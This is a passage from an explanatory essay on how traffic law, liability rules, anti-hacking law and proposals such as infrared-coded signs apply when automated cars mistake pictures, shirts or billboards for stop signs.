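It is hard to tell whether state law bans a billboard when only the picture on it resembles a stop sign. The billboard as a whole is a large rectangle, and Weedman's also shows a giant police officer. A court that considered the whole panel would probably allow it. The billboard's owner could also matter. Illinois bans only unauthorised signs, and the federal ban covers three classes of private and informational sign but not official notices. A school district with legal authority to put up a safety poster might be free to show a stop sign that a private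 advertiser could not.

FHWA's manual reserves the octagon for stop signs, but that rule covers only traffic control devices, so an octagonal shop sign doesn't break it.

The state ban applies more clearly to a picture on a truck's rear door than to the school-bus billboard, because a truck is "upon" the highway. Real signs carried as cargo are harder to classify. A highway department's crew has authority to put them up, but the signs have no legal force while they're being transported, and it's unclear whether carrying them face outwards counts as displaying them.

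Read literally, Illinois's ban covers a person who wears a stop-sign shirt on a sidewalk, because the shirt displays, in view of a highway, a marking that resembles an official sign. The state could hardly enforce the ban against everyone who wears such a shirt, and a wearer would probably raise a free-speech defence. Carr's case in Arizona was different because he wore the shirt to make cars stop. A state that also forbids displays that attempt to direct traffic, as Illinois does, would have a better argument against him than against someone who wore the shirt only as clothing.

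The Uniform Vehicle Code also has a model provision for parking areas, which FHWA's manual does not cover. The provision requires signs meant to regulate traffic on private property used by the public to follow the state's manual. FHWA encourages states to adopt it, which could remove some home-made stop signs but would not affect advertisements, because they are not meant to regulate traffic.

### The driver, the carmaker and the advertiser

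When a car is using driver assistance, responsibility begins with the person in the driver's seat. The clearest official decision is the one against the Li Auto owner in Hubei, though the police made it, not a court. They decided fault between the two drivers, but not whether the owner could recover the cost from Li Auto, whose software had made the mistake.

No comparable decision appears to exist for a stop sign. A carmaker could point to its warnings, such as the warning in Tesla's manual that the function may detect stop signs inaccurately. An owner could reply that a warning helps little when the car brakes before the driver can react. The Australian class action may test part of this argument.

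Regulators can also hold a manufacturer responsible without deciding who pays for a crash. NHTSA can press for a recall, and under Waymo's recalls over school buses and construction zones, the company was responsible for its software's behaviour. NHTSA did not press for a recall over Tesla's unexpected braking.

A robotaxi has no driver to share the blame, so police have sometimes had nobody to ticket. NACTO, an association of 100 North American cities and transit agencies, reported in *Principles for Autonomous Vehicles on City Streets* (2024) that police in Las Vegas, Phoenix and San Francisco could not write tickets for moving violations without a driver. Arizona told police to ticket the company that owned the car, which NACTO called "a challenging and often infeasible task". But Waymo has received citations for passing school buses, so ticketing a company is possible in some places.

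An advertiser is less likely to be sued. Someone hurt in a rear-end crash would probably have to prove that the car stopped because of the advertisement, and that the advertiser should have foreseen it. Few companies could have foreseen such a stop before Tesla released its stop-sign function in 2020. Burger King is unusual because it knew about the error and promoted it, which critics called irresponsible. Even so, the company did not put up its restaurant signs to stop cars, and nobody appears to have sued it over the campaign.

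### Provoking a car on purpose

It is unsettled whether fooling a car with a picture counts as hacking. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) examines the question under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. The essay is legal opinion, based on hypothetical cases and on court decisions about other machines.

In one of the cases, the founder of a driverless-car company defaces stop signs near a competitor's plant so that the competitor's cars will misread them, and someone is hurt. The act punishes a person who knowingly transmits "information" or a "command" to a protected computer and so causes damage without authorisation. On one reading, the altered sign transmits information to the car. Courts have interpreted "information" broadly before. In *United States v. Mitra*, a court applied the act to a man who jammed a police and emergency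 dispatch system with a radio signal.

On the other reading, the founder did not break into anything. The car's camera is meant to take in whatever is on the road, and changing what it records is very different from sending it malicious code. In *United States v. Kane*, a court refused to apply the act to a gambler who had found a sequence of buttons that made an electronic poker machine pay out, because he had not bypassed any security measure. Calo and colleagues concluded that the law is unclear.

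Prosecutors would have a weaker case against Carr for wearing the T-shirt than against someone who defaced a stop sign, because people may wear what they like but have no right to alter a public sign. Calo and colleagues point out this difference when they compare the founder with a shoplifter who wears make-up to fool a face-recognition camera. Prosecutors would also have to show a serious effect, such as $5,000 in losses or a threat to public safety. One needless stop would seldom cost $5,000, though a stop in fast traffic could threaten safety. Prosecutors could argue that Carr caused damage by keeping the owner from using the robotaxi, since courts have counted reduced use of a system as damage. Ordinary offences such as obstructing traffic would probably be easier to prove.

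The uncertainty also affects research. In 2018 the act had no exception for people who test systems to make them safer, and Calo and colleagues warned that this could discourage useful work. The Ben-Gurion team mostly avoided the problem by using closed roads, but someone who repeated Carr's trials would be testing another company's cars on a public street.

The act does not make a manufacturer liable for designing a vulnerable product. Calo and colleagues think a company that fails to anticipate such tricks is as irresponsible as one with poor computer security. They describe cases in which the Federal Trade Commission pursued companies for poor security as an unfair practice, but those cases involved exposed personal data, not cars tricked into braking.

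### Should the signs change or the cars?

Nobody appears to have campaigned to keep images away from roads just because cars misread them. Such a rule would be hard to write, since the images that fool a car change with each software update. It would also have to cover much more than signs, since the Hubei crash began with a picture of a van.

The more developed proposal is to mark the real signs. *“Invisible” 2D Bar Code to Enable Machine Readability of Road Signs*, by Snyder, Dunn and colleagues, describes a transparent film carrying a square code that drivers can't see but that looks dark to an infrared camera. The code could identify the sign and its exact position. The researchers work for 3M, which makes reflective sheeting for road signs and would gain from selling a more advanced kind. They mainly argue that signs should change to suit machines, as they once changed to suit drivers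 at night.

In the summer of 2017 the team put the code on 15 signs in a construction zone on Interstate 75 near Detroit. The first version was readable from an average of 36 m by day. After the team improved the material and software, the average rose to 95 m by day and 86 m at night. A car travelling at 35 mph can stop gently in 95 m.

The range depended heavily on the camera. The code was 0.56 m wide and 11 squares across, so each square was about 5 cm wide. The camera spread 2,448 pixels over a view only 29.6 degrees wide, which gives it a focal length of about 4,600 pixels. At 95 m, each square was therefore about 2.5 pixels wide in the image. A camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, like the one in the earlier examples, would have to be within about 20 m for the squares to be that wide. Cars would thus need a narrow-angle infrared camera and an infrared lamp, as well as the new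 signs.

FHWA's rules might allow an infrared code. They generally prohibit sign faces from carrying scannable graphics that give road users information, but allow such graphics where drivers can't readily see them and only pedestrians, people in parked vehicles or driving automation systems are meant to use them. If an infrared code didn't qualify, a road authority would need FHWA's approval for an experiment. These provisions come from the December 2023 edition, which FHWA revised in December 2025.

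A code would help cars confirm real signs long before it helped them reject false ones. A valid code would show that a stop sign in front of a billboard was real. But a missing code would mean little while most real signs lacked one. If half of all stop signs carried codes and the car read every code correctly, finding none would halve the odds that a sign was real. At 99% coverage, it would divide them by 100, as much as the advertising panel did in the earlier example. Road authorities would have to replace nearly all their signs before the code prevented many needless stops.

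The code would not be hard to copy either. The 11-square version carries 48 bits of data, enough for a reference number but far too few for a digital signature, which usually takes several hundred bits. Its error correction helps when dirt or obstructions hide part of the code, but it doesn't prevent forgery. A car could still detect a copy used elsewhere by checking the sign's position, but because the code holds so little data, the car would probably have to look that position up in a complete register of signs.

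NACTO argues the opposite, that automated vehicles should work in "current real-world conditions" without cities having to rebuild streets or pay for changes that mainly help such cars. It objects to Part 5 of FHWA's manual, a new part on automated vehicles, because it believes the part "absolves AV companies of the responsibility" to build cars that are safe on existing roads. NACTO speaks for the authorities that would buy many of the new signs, so it has an interest too. Its position is still more practical for dealing with false stop signs, because a city could pay for thousands of coded signs and see little benefit for years.

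NACTO wants federal safety standards for automated vehicles rather than new signs. The standards would include a "vision test" or "driving test" covering electronic signs, bad weather and officials directing traffic by hand. NACTO does not list pictures of traffic signs, but a regulator could easily add them by putting a poster, a truck door and a shirt with printed signs on the test course. NACTO also wants companies to report malfunctions and remote interventions that don't end in a crash, which could put some of robotaxis' needless stops on the official record.
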